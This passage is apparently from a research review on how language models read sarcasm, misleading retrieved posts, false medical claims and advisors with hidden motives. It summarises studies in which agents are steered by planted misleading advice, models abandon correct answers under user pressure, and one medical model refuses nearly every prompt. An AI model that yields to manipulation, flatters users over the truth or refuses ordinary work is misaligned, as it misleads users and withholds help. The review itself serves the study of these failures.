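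But Haman's test leaves out most of what makes real posts hard to interpret. Each test post contains everything a reader needs to understand it. Three leading AI models, two of which had also written the posts, labelled them. Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed, then checked those by hand. A near-perfect score therefore shows that cheap models can match expensive ones on clear cases, but not that they would understand a tweet about a book signing.

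Haman ran the models in September 2025, and no one seems to have published comparable scores for models released in 2026. Scores on clear cases rose quickly, so the poor results from 2024 and early 2025 are weak evidence about what the best current models can do. The missing context is a more lasting problem, because even a better model would still need information about what happened at the signing. Yazhou Zhang, who led the Tianjin study, told IBM Think that sarcasm detection already shows practical potential for simple expressions but remains unreliable in open-ended dialogue.

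### Spotting, restating and predicting

A single score for "understanding sarcasm" can combine three different abilities: detecting that a post is sarcastic, identifying what its author meant, and predicting how other people will read it. A model that does one of these well may do another badly.

Most of the tests above measure whether models can spot sarcasm. Yi and colleagues also had models rewrite ironic posts in plain words, then compared the results with rewrites by the people who had posted them. One person had written, "I think my husband has lost the ability to find the kitchen." She said she was asking him for a cup of tea, but the model rewrote the post to say that her husband seemed to have trouble locating the kitchen. Another post congratulated someone on how well their team had played. The model rewrote this as a statement that the team had played poorly, while the writer had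 meant to say sorry that it lost. The model had detected the irony and reversed the right word, but its rewrite turned gentle sympathy into criticism.

Yi and colleagues scored the rewrites by converting each sentence into numbers and measuring how close it was to the version by the post's writer. Their best method usually scored between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. This probably overstates the models' understanding, because two sentences can share a subject and most of their words but differ in meaning. The models' rewrites were consistently closer to the literal wording of the posts than to what the writers said they had meant.

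Kruger and colleagues' senders were bad at predicting how others would read what they wrote. An agent needs this ability when it writes a post itself, or when a user asks why a remark caused an argument. To learn an author's opinion of a product, it instead needs to know what the author intended. Oprea and Magdy similarly recommend considering the author's intention in studies of opinion, and the possible interpretations of different audiences in detecting hate speech.

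The labels determine which of these abilities a test measures. A model that agrees with the readers of the debate posts has predicted their judgments, but may not have understood the author. The difference is less clear in some popular collections. For one collection, researchers searched for tweets whose authors had added hashtags such as #irony, then removed the hashtags and had other people decide which tweets were ironic.

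### From a label to an answer

Nearly all of these experiments present a short post and ask outright whether it is sarcastic. The question is a hint that an agent answering a user doesn't get. Suppose a user asks whether some headphones can survive rain, and the agent finds the comment "Completely waterproof, as long as you leave them in the box." A model that would label this sarcastic if asked might still report that one owner found the headphones waterproof, because it was looking for information about rain. A model that is poor at labeling sarcasm might answer correctly because the manufacturer's page says to keep the headphones dry. Only tests that include sarcastic passages among the sources for a question can directly measure whether sarcasm misleads an agent.

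Labels for whole posts also hide which part the author didn't mean, such as the word "helpfully" in the example of the clerk who "helpfully" shut the door. According to Ghosh and colleagues, annotators of one collection of debate posts were told to mark a post as sarcastic if any part of it was. A detector that learned this rule would flag a long, careful review because of one sarcastic sentence.

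## Experiments that give models posts as evidence

The most direct way to learn whether a post misleads a model is to include it among the sources for a question and score the model's answer. Researchers have tried this with sarcastic rewrites of encyclopedia passages, Reddit posts about politics and false medical advice. But a wrong answer can mean either that the model misread an author who was joking or that it believed a sincere author who was mistaken.

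### Questions answered from sarcastic passages

Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, retrieved passages for each question in Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, and had five language models rewrite the passages sarcastically. The rewriting prompt defined sarcasm as saying one thing while meaning the opposite, and asked for it to be subtle. Some rewrites kept the original facts. For the others, a model first changed facts in the passage, including the answer to the question if it appeared there, and the altered passage was then made sarcastic using another prompt.

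Reichman and colleagues built four test sets from this material:

- *Original* uses the Wikipedia passages unchanged.
- *Sarcastic* replaces every passage with a sarcastic version that keeps the facts.
- *Planted* puts a sarcastic passage with altered facts just before each of the first two correct passages. It also makes a fifth of the passages without the answer sarcastic.
- *Searched* adds the altered passages to the collection and lets the search system decide which of them to return.

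Four models then answered the questions using the top ten passages. Reichman and colleagues tried three remedies. They prompted the model to consider the intent behind each passage. They also tagged each passage using a small sarcasm detector they had trained on the Reddit comments in SARC. Finally, they had a separate model rewrite the passages in a neutral tone before the answering model saw them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the prompt and the tags combined.

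| Model | Method | Original | Sarcastic | Planted | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary prompt | 45.6 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| | Intent prompt and tags | 49.0 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| | Neutral rewriting | 48.1 | 50.7 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Ordinary prompt | 50.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 | 46.2 |
| | Intent prompt and tags | 47.6 | 46.4 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| | Neutral rewriting | 50.7 | 52.3 | 47.2 | 48.1 |
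| Mistral 8B | Ordinary prompt | 46.3 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| | Intent prompt and tags | 46.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| | Neutral rewriting | 45.4 | 45.6 | 40.4 | 41.5 |
| Mistral Large | Ordinary prompt | 46.4 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| | Intent prompt and tags | 47.0 | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.2 |
| | Neutral rewriting | 46.6 | 45.9 | 43.4 | 44.7 |

Sarcasm alone barely lowered accuracy. With the ordinary prompt, the four models averaged 47.3% on the original passages and 46.9% on the sarcastic ones, and only the larger Llama lost more than a point. Altered facts lowered the average more, to 42.7% on the planted set and 43.4% on the searched set. The size of the drop depended on the order of the passages. The smaller Llama got 41.4% right when the altered passage came before the correct one and 45.5% when it came after, almost the same as with no altered passages.

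The drop from altered facts doesn't show a failure to understand irony. In these passages, the facts were altered first, and a model added the sarcastic tone afterwards. Suppose the original says that a bridge opened in 1937 and the altered version says 1952. The sarcastic rewrite might be "Oh, what a thrill it must have been when the bridge finally opened in 1952." The writer is mocking the excitement, not the date. Nothing in the sentence suggests that 1952 is wrong, so a person who didn't know the bridge would believe it too.

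Reichman and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognize when sarcasm signals misinformation, but sarcasm did so in their test only because of how they built it. A model that learned to disbelieve sarcastic passages would score better on their test, but would also reject the sarcastic suitcase review whose writer truthfully reported a broken wheel.

The results for the remedies are mixed, and the paper's text and table give conflicting figures for the intent prompt. According to the text, the prompt improved the larger Llama by 3.9%. In the table, it lowered that model's score on all four sets, by between 2.0 and 3.3 points. The table is probably right, because the text elsewhere gives an average gain of 2.64% for the two Llamas, which is close to the average of the larger model's losses and the smaller one's gains in the table.

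The prompt clearly helped the smaller Llama, but perhaps not by helping it interpret sarcasm. The model's score rose from 45.6% to 49.0% on the original passages, which had no added sarcasm. In a separate test on the same model, the instruction without the tags produced nearly all of this gain. The tags without the instruction made no difference on the original passages, but raised the score on the planted set from 41.4% to 43.8%. Tagged passages in that set often had altered facts, so the model may simply have discounted tagged passages.

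Rewriting sarcastic passages in neutral language raised both Llamas' scores on them but slightly lowered the Mistrals'. It can also remove the point of a post. In one of the paper's examples, a real Reddit comment mocks a store's prices by protesting that a computer is "only $1999.99". The neutral version accurately states that the computer costs $1999.99, but a user who wanted to know whether it was good value would no longer learn that the commenter thought it expensive.

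The rewritten passages were also much easier to recognize as sarcastic than real posts. The detector classified 96.9% of passages correctly, whereas the programs in Oprea and Magdy's test did poorly on real tweets. This may be partly because the detector only had to tell sarcasm from flat encyclopedia prose.

Reichman and colleagues added about a million sarcastic passages to the collection, where they made up 4.5% of the total. Depending on the search system, these passages took between 9.7% and 16.2% of the top places in the results. They were machine-written, and such text may rank well for reasons unrelated to sarcasm, but the results at least show that ranking by closeness in meaning doesn't filter out sarcastic passages.

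### Reddit posts and political claims

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used posts written by people. Its dataset, RAGuard, pairs 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates with 16,331 documents from Reddit. Half of the claims are true and half false, according to the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. A model has to decide whether each claim is true, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

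| Model | No documents | One document | Five documents | Only "misleading" documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
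| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

The two middle columns show ordinary retrieval, in which software chose the documents closest in meaning to the claim. All eight models did worse with these documents than with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74.5% to 68.6% with five documents, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 70.0% to 57.8%. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and o4-mini lost less than two points. Scores fell even though the prompt warned the models that the context was not always relevant or correct.

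Readers who weigh evidence correctly should not become less accurate, on average, by reading more of it, because they can always keep their first opinion. The losses in accuracy therefore suggest that the models gave the posts too much weight, much as Kawada and Kellis found in their arithmetic tests. However, PolitiFact's verdicts are public, and the models may have seen many of them in training. A Reddit discussion can hardly improve on a remembered verdict, so the test may understate how useful retrieval is for unfamiliar questions.

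Some errors that Zeng and colleagues describe come from misjudging what a post asserts. One model took a frustrated user's question, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", as confirmation of a claim about a tax increase. The question suggests that the writer feels overtaxed, but it doesn't assert that any tax went up. Another time, a model accepted a figure of 300 billion because of a post that mentioned an unrelated cost of 300 million dollars. Models also used posts about one year to judge claims about another.

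The last column of the table looks far worse, with every model below 50%, but much of this drop follows from how Zeng and colleagues chose the documents. They showed GPT-4 each document with its claim and asked whether, based on the document, it agreed with the claim. They labeled the document "supporting" if GPT-4's answer matched PolitiFact's verdict and "misleading" if it contradicted the verdict. Because the misleading documents (11% of the total) had already led a strong model to the wrong answer, it is not surprising that other models went wrong on them too.

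GPT-4 may have read some of these documents correctly. If a post wrongly denies a true claim, a model asked what the post supports should answer that it contradicts the claim. The "misleading" label covers both this case and posts that GPT-4 misread. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the label describes a document's effect on models, and they checked part of the labeling with two other models, which mostly agreed with GPT-4. This agreement makes it less likely that the labels reflect a quirk of GPT-4, but it doesn't remove the effect of selecting documents by the errors they produce.

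The results for ordinary retrieval are better evidence, since the search software had no access to the labels. It returned a misleading document for 21% of claims when it fetched one document, and at least one misleading document for 45% when it fetched five. Zeng and colleagues report that irrelevant documents, which made up 72% of the collection, also did harm, cutting Llama 3's accuracy from 61.1% to 50.2%.

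Zeng and colleagues also compared the models with people, but with only four people and 64 claims. The two people with little political knowledge did better after reading a document about each claim, and the two experts did about equally well with and without one. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that people resist misleading posts better than models do, but the mix of documents could raise people's accuracy and lower the models' even if neither resisted misleading posts. Of the 64 documents, 36 were supporting, 20 were misleading and 8 were unrelated. Someone who knew nothing about politics, followed every document that took a side and guessed on the rest would get about 62% right, up from 50%. A model that started at 67% and did the same would drop to about 62%.

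The experts' steady results are harder to explain this way. However, the experts had judged the same claims without the documents a few moments earlier and could stand by their first answers, whereas the models had no earlier answers to stand by.

Corrective RAG, a method designed to deal with poor retrieval, did not solve the problem. It estimates how relevant the retrieved documents are and searches the web when the estimate isn't high enough, which happened for 70% of the claims. Llama 2 got 37.2% of the claims right with this method, compared with 50.6% when it had no documents. Checking relevance offers little protection here because a post can be relevant to a claim and still be wrong about it.

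RAGuard's posts are also unusual as testimony, because people who discuss the federal budget on Reddit are mostly arguing about things they have read elsewhere. A tenant, by contrast, knows firsthand whether a landlord returned a deposit. The results are a good reason to be cautious about posts on public controversies, but they are much weaker evidence about posts whose authors saw what they describe.

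### False medical advice in hospital notes and posts

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues compared forum posts with a much more authoritative source, the discharge notes that hospitals write when a patient leaves. They gave 20 language models false medical claims in three kinds of text. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. Physicians also selected 140 examples of misinformation from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third kind of text was 300 *vignettes*, or short invented cases. In a neutral prompt, the researchers asked the model to look for medically incorrect or made-up information.

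According to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*, models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the neutral prompts with discharge notes and 8.9% of those with social media posts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the rate for vignettes as low but gives no figure. The average across all neutral prompts was 31.7%, which depends heavily on the mix of texts. If models accepted false claims in vignettes about as rarely as in posts, discharge notes must have made up roughly 60% of the prompts.

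Accounts of the study differ on its size. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reposts a commentary from The Lancet, reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

The two prompt totals probably come from different ways of counting. There were 158,000 neutral prompts. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that the team posed each one once in neutral form and ten more times with a logical fallacy added, which makes about 1.74 million. According to Science-Based Medicine, a model answered two questions each time, one about false content and one about faulty reasoning, and counting both gives 3.48 million. This doesn't explain why the press release gives nine models. Reuters' *Medical misinformation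 more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives 20 models alongside "more than 1 million prompts", so the nine may be an error or refer to a subset.

Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while some small models accepted more than 60%. Extra medical training did not make models safer. Digital Health Insights' *AI is susceptible to authoritative-sounding false health claims, just like humans* (2026) puts the rate for specialized medical models at 30% to 55%.

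The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% may not be due to the source alone, because the notes and the posts contained different false claims. Science-Based Medicine overlooks this difference when it attributes the gap to the source and describes the posts as the same false claims in a casual style. The physicians made up the claims in the notes, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding in the esophagus or to avoid citrus before laboratory tests. The posts repeated rumors that were already circulating, such as the claim that taking Tylenol during pregnancy causes autism. A model's training data may have included many rebuttals of such rumors, so the model could reject them without considering where they appeared.

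Adding fallacies to the prompt gives a cleaner comparison, because the false claim itself stayed the same. Acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when the prompt included a senior clinician's endorsement of the recommendation, and fell to 12% when it included a claim that many people supported the recommendation. The models may have learned that popularity is a poor argument in medicine, or the odd wording may have signaled that something was wrong. For social media posts, the senior clinician's endorsement made no material difference. These results suggest that an explicit appeal to authority has a small effect, much smaller than the gap between notes and posts.

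A low acceptance rate is also not enough to show good judgment, because every text included a false claim. A model that distrusted everything on Reddit would have scored perfectly on the posts, but it would be useless to someone looking for another patient's honest account of a side effect. One medical model, MediPhi, reached 0% acceptance because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

The neutral prompts may also have made the models more careful than usual by telling them to look for errors. An earlier study by the same group, which Medical Economics (2025) describes, tested six models on 300 cases that each included one false detail, such as a disease that doesn't exist. Without safeguards, the models repeated the false detail or elaborated on it in up to 83% of cases. The two studies used different tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, an agent reading a page to answer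 a user is more like the models in the earlier study, since nobody has told it that the page may be wrong.

### Tone and source are not sincerity

The experiments only partly support the conclusion of Eyal Klang, who co-led the Lancet study, that what matters to these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written." *Register* is the style of language that suits a setting, such as the clipped instructions of a hospital note or the chatty tone of a forum. The medical results suggest that models respond to register, to the apparent source, or to both, although differences between the claims explain an unknown share of the gap.

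By contrast, Reichman and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when they made every passage sarcastic but kept the facts. One explanation is that their models had to find an answer in the passages, such as a name or a date, while the models in the medical study had to judge whether a claim was correct. Tone may well affect a model's output when it evaluates a statement but not when it only extracts an answer, which is much of what an agent does when it answers questions from retrieved posts.

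An agent should start out more confident in a recommendation from a hospital note than in one from an anonymous post, because the professionals who write hospital notes know the patient and answer for mistakes. But the agent should not let the source outweigh content that is clearly dangerous, such as a recommendation to treat internal bleeding with cold milk, which is not a treatment for it.

But trusting a source is different from judging whether its author is sincere. Many people who repeat a health rumor on Reddit believe it, while the physicians who wrote the false recommendations for the notes knew they were false. If the models had ranked these texts by their authors' sincerity, they would probably have trusted the posts more than the notes. Most of the posts were wrong because their authors didn't know enough about medicine. In that case an agent might look for a better-informed source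 on the same treatment, whereas it should ignore a joke altogether.

A model that judged sincerity by register could be fooled by deadpan jokes that imitate serious advice, such as the glue recipe. It would also tend to reject sincere people who write casually, as Reddit Answers seems to do when it favors formal comments. Even being suspicious of Reddit in general doesn't fully protect a model. Several models in the medical study endorsed a claim from the posts about inserting garlic into the rectum.

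### Search agents and newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and they could use only the texts they were given. A search agent can look for more evidence if something seems wrong, though work from 2026 suggests that agents often don't.

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) tests six leading models on a small artificial internet where accurate information is freely available. The models' accuracy collapsed when one plausible but false article appeared at the top of the search results. They did little extra searching, and their confidence poorly matched their accuracy. Access to accurate sources doesn't help an agent that sees no reason to check a claim. The effect of placing the false article first resembles the smaller Llama's results, where an altered passage did almost all its damage when it came before the correct one.

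*DeepStress* (2026) separates influences that the medical study mixed together. For each search an agent makes, a simulator writes a page and controls whether it looks credible, whether it is relevant and whether its claims are true. Apparent credibility depends on the page's style, structure and web address, and pages meant to look untrustworthy get domains from a list of fake and misleading websites. Unlike the medical study, this design can show whether an agent rejects true statements on disreputable-looking pages. It would still not test how an agent handles jokes, because the false claims on simulated pages have no author who expects readers to see through them.

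*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) plants wrong values in search results, then grades which value the answer commits to and whether it warns that the results may be unreliable. Its grading rules don't count the phrase "according to the search results" as a warning. That seems right, because a user can't tell from the phrase whether the agent had any doubts. For the same reason, "according to a Reddit user" would be an inadequate warning about a recipe the agent suspected was a joke.

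Doubtful sources are common in ordinary use as well. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed 187 answers that drew on web search and flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of them. In total, they flagged about a tenth of all the web sources cited. For answers based on a curated collection, the share with a flagged source was 6%, but the comparison favors the curated collection because the experts checked its local articles only for whether they were up to date.

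Small differences in what a search returns can change the answer. When Goyal and colleagues repeated their questions to Reddit Answers, they traced nearly all the variation between answers to the posts it had retrieved. A user who asks the same question about sliding cheese twice may therefore get sensible advice the first time and a joke the second.

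## Experiments on whether models allow for a speaker's motives

Someone who earns a commission on mattresses can write a review that reads like an honest one. The review isn't ironic, and everyone in the thread may take it seriously, so an agent has to ask what the writer gains if people believe it. Adjusting how much to believe a speaker based on their knowledge and motives is called *vigilance*. Several recent experiments test whether language models can do this, and some also test whether more vigilant models reject good advice.

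### The two parts of vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. These mechanisms assess both a speaker's competence, or whether they know the subject, and their motives, or whether they want to inform the listener or mislead them. Sperber and colleagues consider motives the bigger problem. Other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things that we don't, so we would usually benefit from relying on their competence. But their interests rarely match ours exactly. A listener wants the truth, while a speaker wants to produce some effect and may do that best with a falsehood.

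A listener can be both vigilant and trusting. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide but watch for anyone careless or aggressive. They also point out that a listener who isn't already watching for signs of trouble may never notice any, which is a problem for the view that people trust by default and become critical only when something seems wrong. An agent that checks a post only if it looks suspicious may miss those signs for the same reason.

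### Advice and spied answers

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, first tested whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant to give them. They adapted a psychology game in which players look at a picture of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more are blue. Player 1 answers 20 easy pictures. Player 2 gets 20 harder pictures with the same answers. For each one, Player 2 makes a guess, sees a number from Player 1, and decides whether to change the guess. The number is either advice, which may be dishonest, or Player 1's real answer, which Player 2 has "spied".

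GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. Like people, they moved their guesses further toward answers they had spied on than toward advice. They also moved further when both players could share a success than when only the winner earned anything.

When the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way toward Player 1's number. People moved 34% of the way toward advice and 37% toward spied answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning can make models too trusting. But the models' first guesses were right only about 16% to 43% of the time, compared with 55% for people, so the models had good reason to follow a player who saw an easier picture.

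A retrieved post falls between advice and an answer obtained by spying, because the agent overhears advice meant for other people. Overhearing a sales pitch, such as the mattress review, doesn't make it more honest.

### How a rational listener treats advice

For a finer test, Wu and colleagues needed a standard of how much a listener should believe a speaker with mixed motives. They took it from Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. As in Kao and Goodman's model of irony, the listener works backward from the speaker's choice of words:

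1. The speaker cares partly about the listener and partly about themselves. If the listener takes action *a*, the listener gains *g*(*a*) and the speaker gains *h*(*a*). The speaker values the outcome at

   *R*(*a*) = λ*g*(*a*) + (1 − λ)*h*(*a*)

   Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone entirely selfish to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener.

2. The speaker tends to choose words *u* that lead to outcomes they value:

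   P(*u* | *g*, *h*, λ) ∝ exp[β Σ *R*(*a*) π(*a* | *u*)], summed over the actions *a*

The term π(*a* | *u*) is the probability that a listener who believed everything would take action *a* after hearing *u*. A higher β means the speaker more consistently picks the most useful words.

3. The vigilant listener considers how likely the speaker would have been to say this if the product were good or bad:

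   P(*g* | *u*) ∝ P(*g*) Σ P(*u* | *g*, *h*, λ) P(*h*) P(λ), summed over the possible values of *h* and λ

In an invented example of how the model behaves, a credit card is equally likely to be good (worth 1 to the listener) or bad (worth −1). The speaker can recommend it or say nothing, and earns the same bonus for either kind of card. A listener who believed everything would sign up after a recommendation and otherwise do nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both speaker and listener. The table shows the probability that a recommended card is good when β is 2.

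| Speaker | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend (λ = 0.9) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

A bonus of 5 lowers trust in both speakers. The friend's recommendation is still good evidence, but the stranger's becomes worthless because the stranger would recommend almost any card. The bonus doesn't turn either recommendation into evidence against the card. That would require the speaker to gain more from a bad card than from a good one, as a scammer might.

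*Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) tests the model's predictions to find out whether people use rational inference or simple rules of thumb to combine a speaker's incentives and intentions.

### Friends, strangers and commissions

In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues varied who made a recommendation and what that person earned from it. A romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbor or a stranger recommended a credit card for a referral bonus of $0 to $1,000. In two other scenarios, doctors prescribed a fictional drug whose maker had paid them up to $10,000, and estate agents recommended a house for a commission of 1% to 20%.

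The language model rated the offer from 0 to 100 for each of the 16 combinations of speaker and payment. In separate conversations, it rated how much the speaker cared about the listener and would value the payment. Wu and colleagues put these two ratings into the rational model, then compared the language model's ratings of the offer with the rational model's predictions and with people's ratings. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

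| Language model | With the rational model | With people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (small) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B (small) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

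The ratings of the four large models without extended reasoning correlated very closely with human judgments. A correlation shows only that two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a model that believed every speaker far too much could still score near 1 if it believed friends more than strangers by about the right proportion.

The reasoning models did worse, especially DeepSeek R1. Its correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the same advice. That is worrying for an agent that works for someone else. But Wu and colleagues limited the reasoning models to 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and R1 often needs more than that to finish reasoning. They also ran these models only 10 times per condition, compared with at least 40 for the others. This is therefore weak evidence that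 reasoning itself makes models less vigilant.

### Real advertisements

The third experiment used 300 randomly chosen sponsored passages from YouTube videos. GPT-4o first replaced brand and product names with general descriptions, so that prior information about them wouldn't affect the models' ratings. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then rated each product, the value of the deal to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers.

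This time the ratings hardly matched the rational model. Across three models and four ways of asking, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence telling the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to its intentions and incentives. All 12 correlations rose, eight of them statistically significantly, but the highest was only 0.31.

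The size of the effect depended on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o, the sentence about intentions and incentives raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.21. A prompt asking what the speaker was trying to achieve and what their likely goals were raised it only to 0.06, and one asking whether the recommendation might be biased raised it to 0.12.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra material in real advertisements distracts the models. With the added sentence, the match was closer for the shortest quarter of the passages than for the longest quarter in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the other two, it was practically zero for both quarters.

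These low correlations show that a model's rating of a product didn't follow from its own ratings of the speaker and the deal. They don't show that the models believed the advertisements, because a model that gave every product a cautious 50 would also have a correlation near zero. The models also had less information than in the second experiment, where the payment ranged from nothing to a large sum and the prompt stated the amount. In the third experiment, every speaker had taken money, and the models had to guess how much it mattered to the speaker. Wu and colleagues did not compare these ratings with people's, so people might match the rational model poorly here too.

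*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of all three experiments set in language teaching. Its "pedagogical vigilance" prompt tells a model to consider whether a teacher is deliberately teaching, how much the teacher cares about long-term learning, and what the teacher gains. The paper reports a correlation of 0.96 with human judgments in the simple setting, and correlations of 0.29 to 0.35 with a rational model on real lessons.

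These results are poor evidence that the prompt works. Chen and colleagues give 30 correlations for ten other models in the simple setting, and all 30 are identical, to the third decimal place, to the ones Wu and colleagues published for credit cards, drugs and houses. New measurements on a different task would almost never match so exactly, so there is no reliable baseline to compare the prompt with. Chen and colleagues also count it as a success that models changed their translations less after a teacher's deliberate feedback, but this wouldn't show vigilance if the feedback was correct, and they don't report whether it was.

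### Advice in the middle of a task

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to act on advice. In 4 tasks, an agent moved between web pages to find a safe download among sites that carried viruses. In 10 others, it chose the best of several online listings, one of which was a scam. In the last 10, it chose which of four code changes would safely repair a program.

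Robinson and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, send the agent suggestions. GPT-5 had the right answer, and they instructed it either to help or to mislead. For example, when the agent was shopping for a 1969 car, GPT-5 tried to mislead it by praising a convertible that cost about half as much as the other cars and telling it to save the difference. They told the agent only that the suggestions came from an external advisor.

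The six agents were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. They succeeded 71% of the time without advice, 91% with good advice and 31% with bad advice. A model that did well without advice could still be misled by bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75% of the web tasks without advice but none with bad advice. On the code tasks, bad advice lowered its success rate only from 70% to 60%.

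The agents could often tell good advice from bad when asked directly. On a scale from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (best possible), they rated misleading suggestions −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents failed because they trusted the advisor without evaluating the advice. That would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that models did better when a prompt reminded them of the speaker's motives.

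Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The other was a program that they call a vigilance harness, which asks a model three separate questions:

1. What action does the advice recommend?
2. How good is that action, from −1 to 1? The model answers without seeing the advisor's arguments.
3. What would the model do without any advice?

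The harness keeps a running estimate λ of how useful the advisor is, starting at 0.5. If the model rates the suggested action *v*, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate *P*, and λ moves part of the way toward it:

*P* = λ(1 + *v*) / [λ(1 + *v*) + (1 − λ)(1 − *v*)]

new λ = λ + 0.5 |*v*| (*P* − λ)

If the advice and the model's own choice differ, the agent follows the advice only when λ is higher than τ, the agent's estimated success rate without help. The table gives the success rates with each remedy. Without advice, the rate was 71%.

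| Remedy | With bad advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

Both remedies made bad advice less harmful, but they also removed most of the benefit of good advice. The harness kept only about 3 of the 20 percentage points that good advice had added, although Robinson and colleagues write that it retains the benefit. Part of the loss follows from the formulas. In the shopping and code tasks the agent makes only one decision, so λ can move only once. Even a perfect rating of 1 raises it only to 0.75, so an agent with a success rate of 75% or more would never accept advice it disagreed with.

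Whether the harness is worth using therefore depends on how common bad advice is. On these figures, agents that got good advice more than about 68% of the time would succeed more often without the harness. On a forum where 90% of advice was good, they would succeed about 85% of the time without it and 73% with it. The harness might still be the better choice where one mistake could install a virus. If good and bad advice were equally common, an agent that ignored all advice could do as well as one using the harness.

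This advisor knew the right answer and wrote each message to steer the agent away from it. Forum posts are rarely that dangerous, so the difference in success rates between good and bad advice probably overstates how far an ordinary paid review would sway an agent.

### Telling correction from manipulation

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off in conversations with users. They picked exam questions that a model consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently answered wrongly. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer to the first group and the right answer to the second. The user simply disagreed, claimed to be an expert, cited a textbook or kept repeating the answer.

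Let *H* be the share of conversations in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and *F* the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong. Basta and colleagues used a measure of discrimination from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A model that gives way equally often to users who are right and users who are wrong has a *d*′ of 0, whether it always gives way or never does. When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave way to 61% of those who were right and 7% of those who were wrong, for a *d*′ of about 1.75. Llama 3.3 70B gave way to 99% and 97%, for a *d*′ of 0.23.

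Of the seven models, only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were good at telling valid corrections from mistaken ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Ministral 3 usually corrected their mistakes, but they also gave up more than half of their correct answers under pressure. Citations were especially persuasive. DeepSeek abandoned a correct answer in 55% of conversations when the user only disagreed, and in 97% when the user cited a textbook that didn't exist. More forceful wording made little difference.

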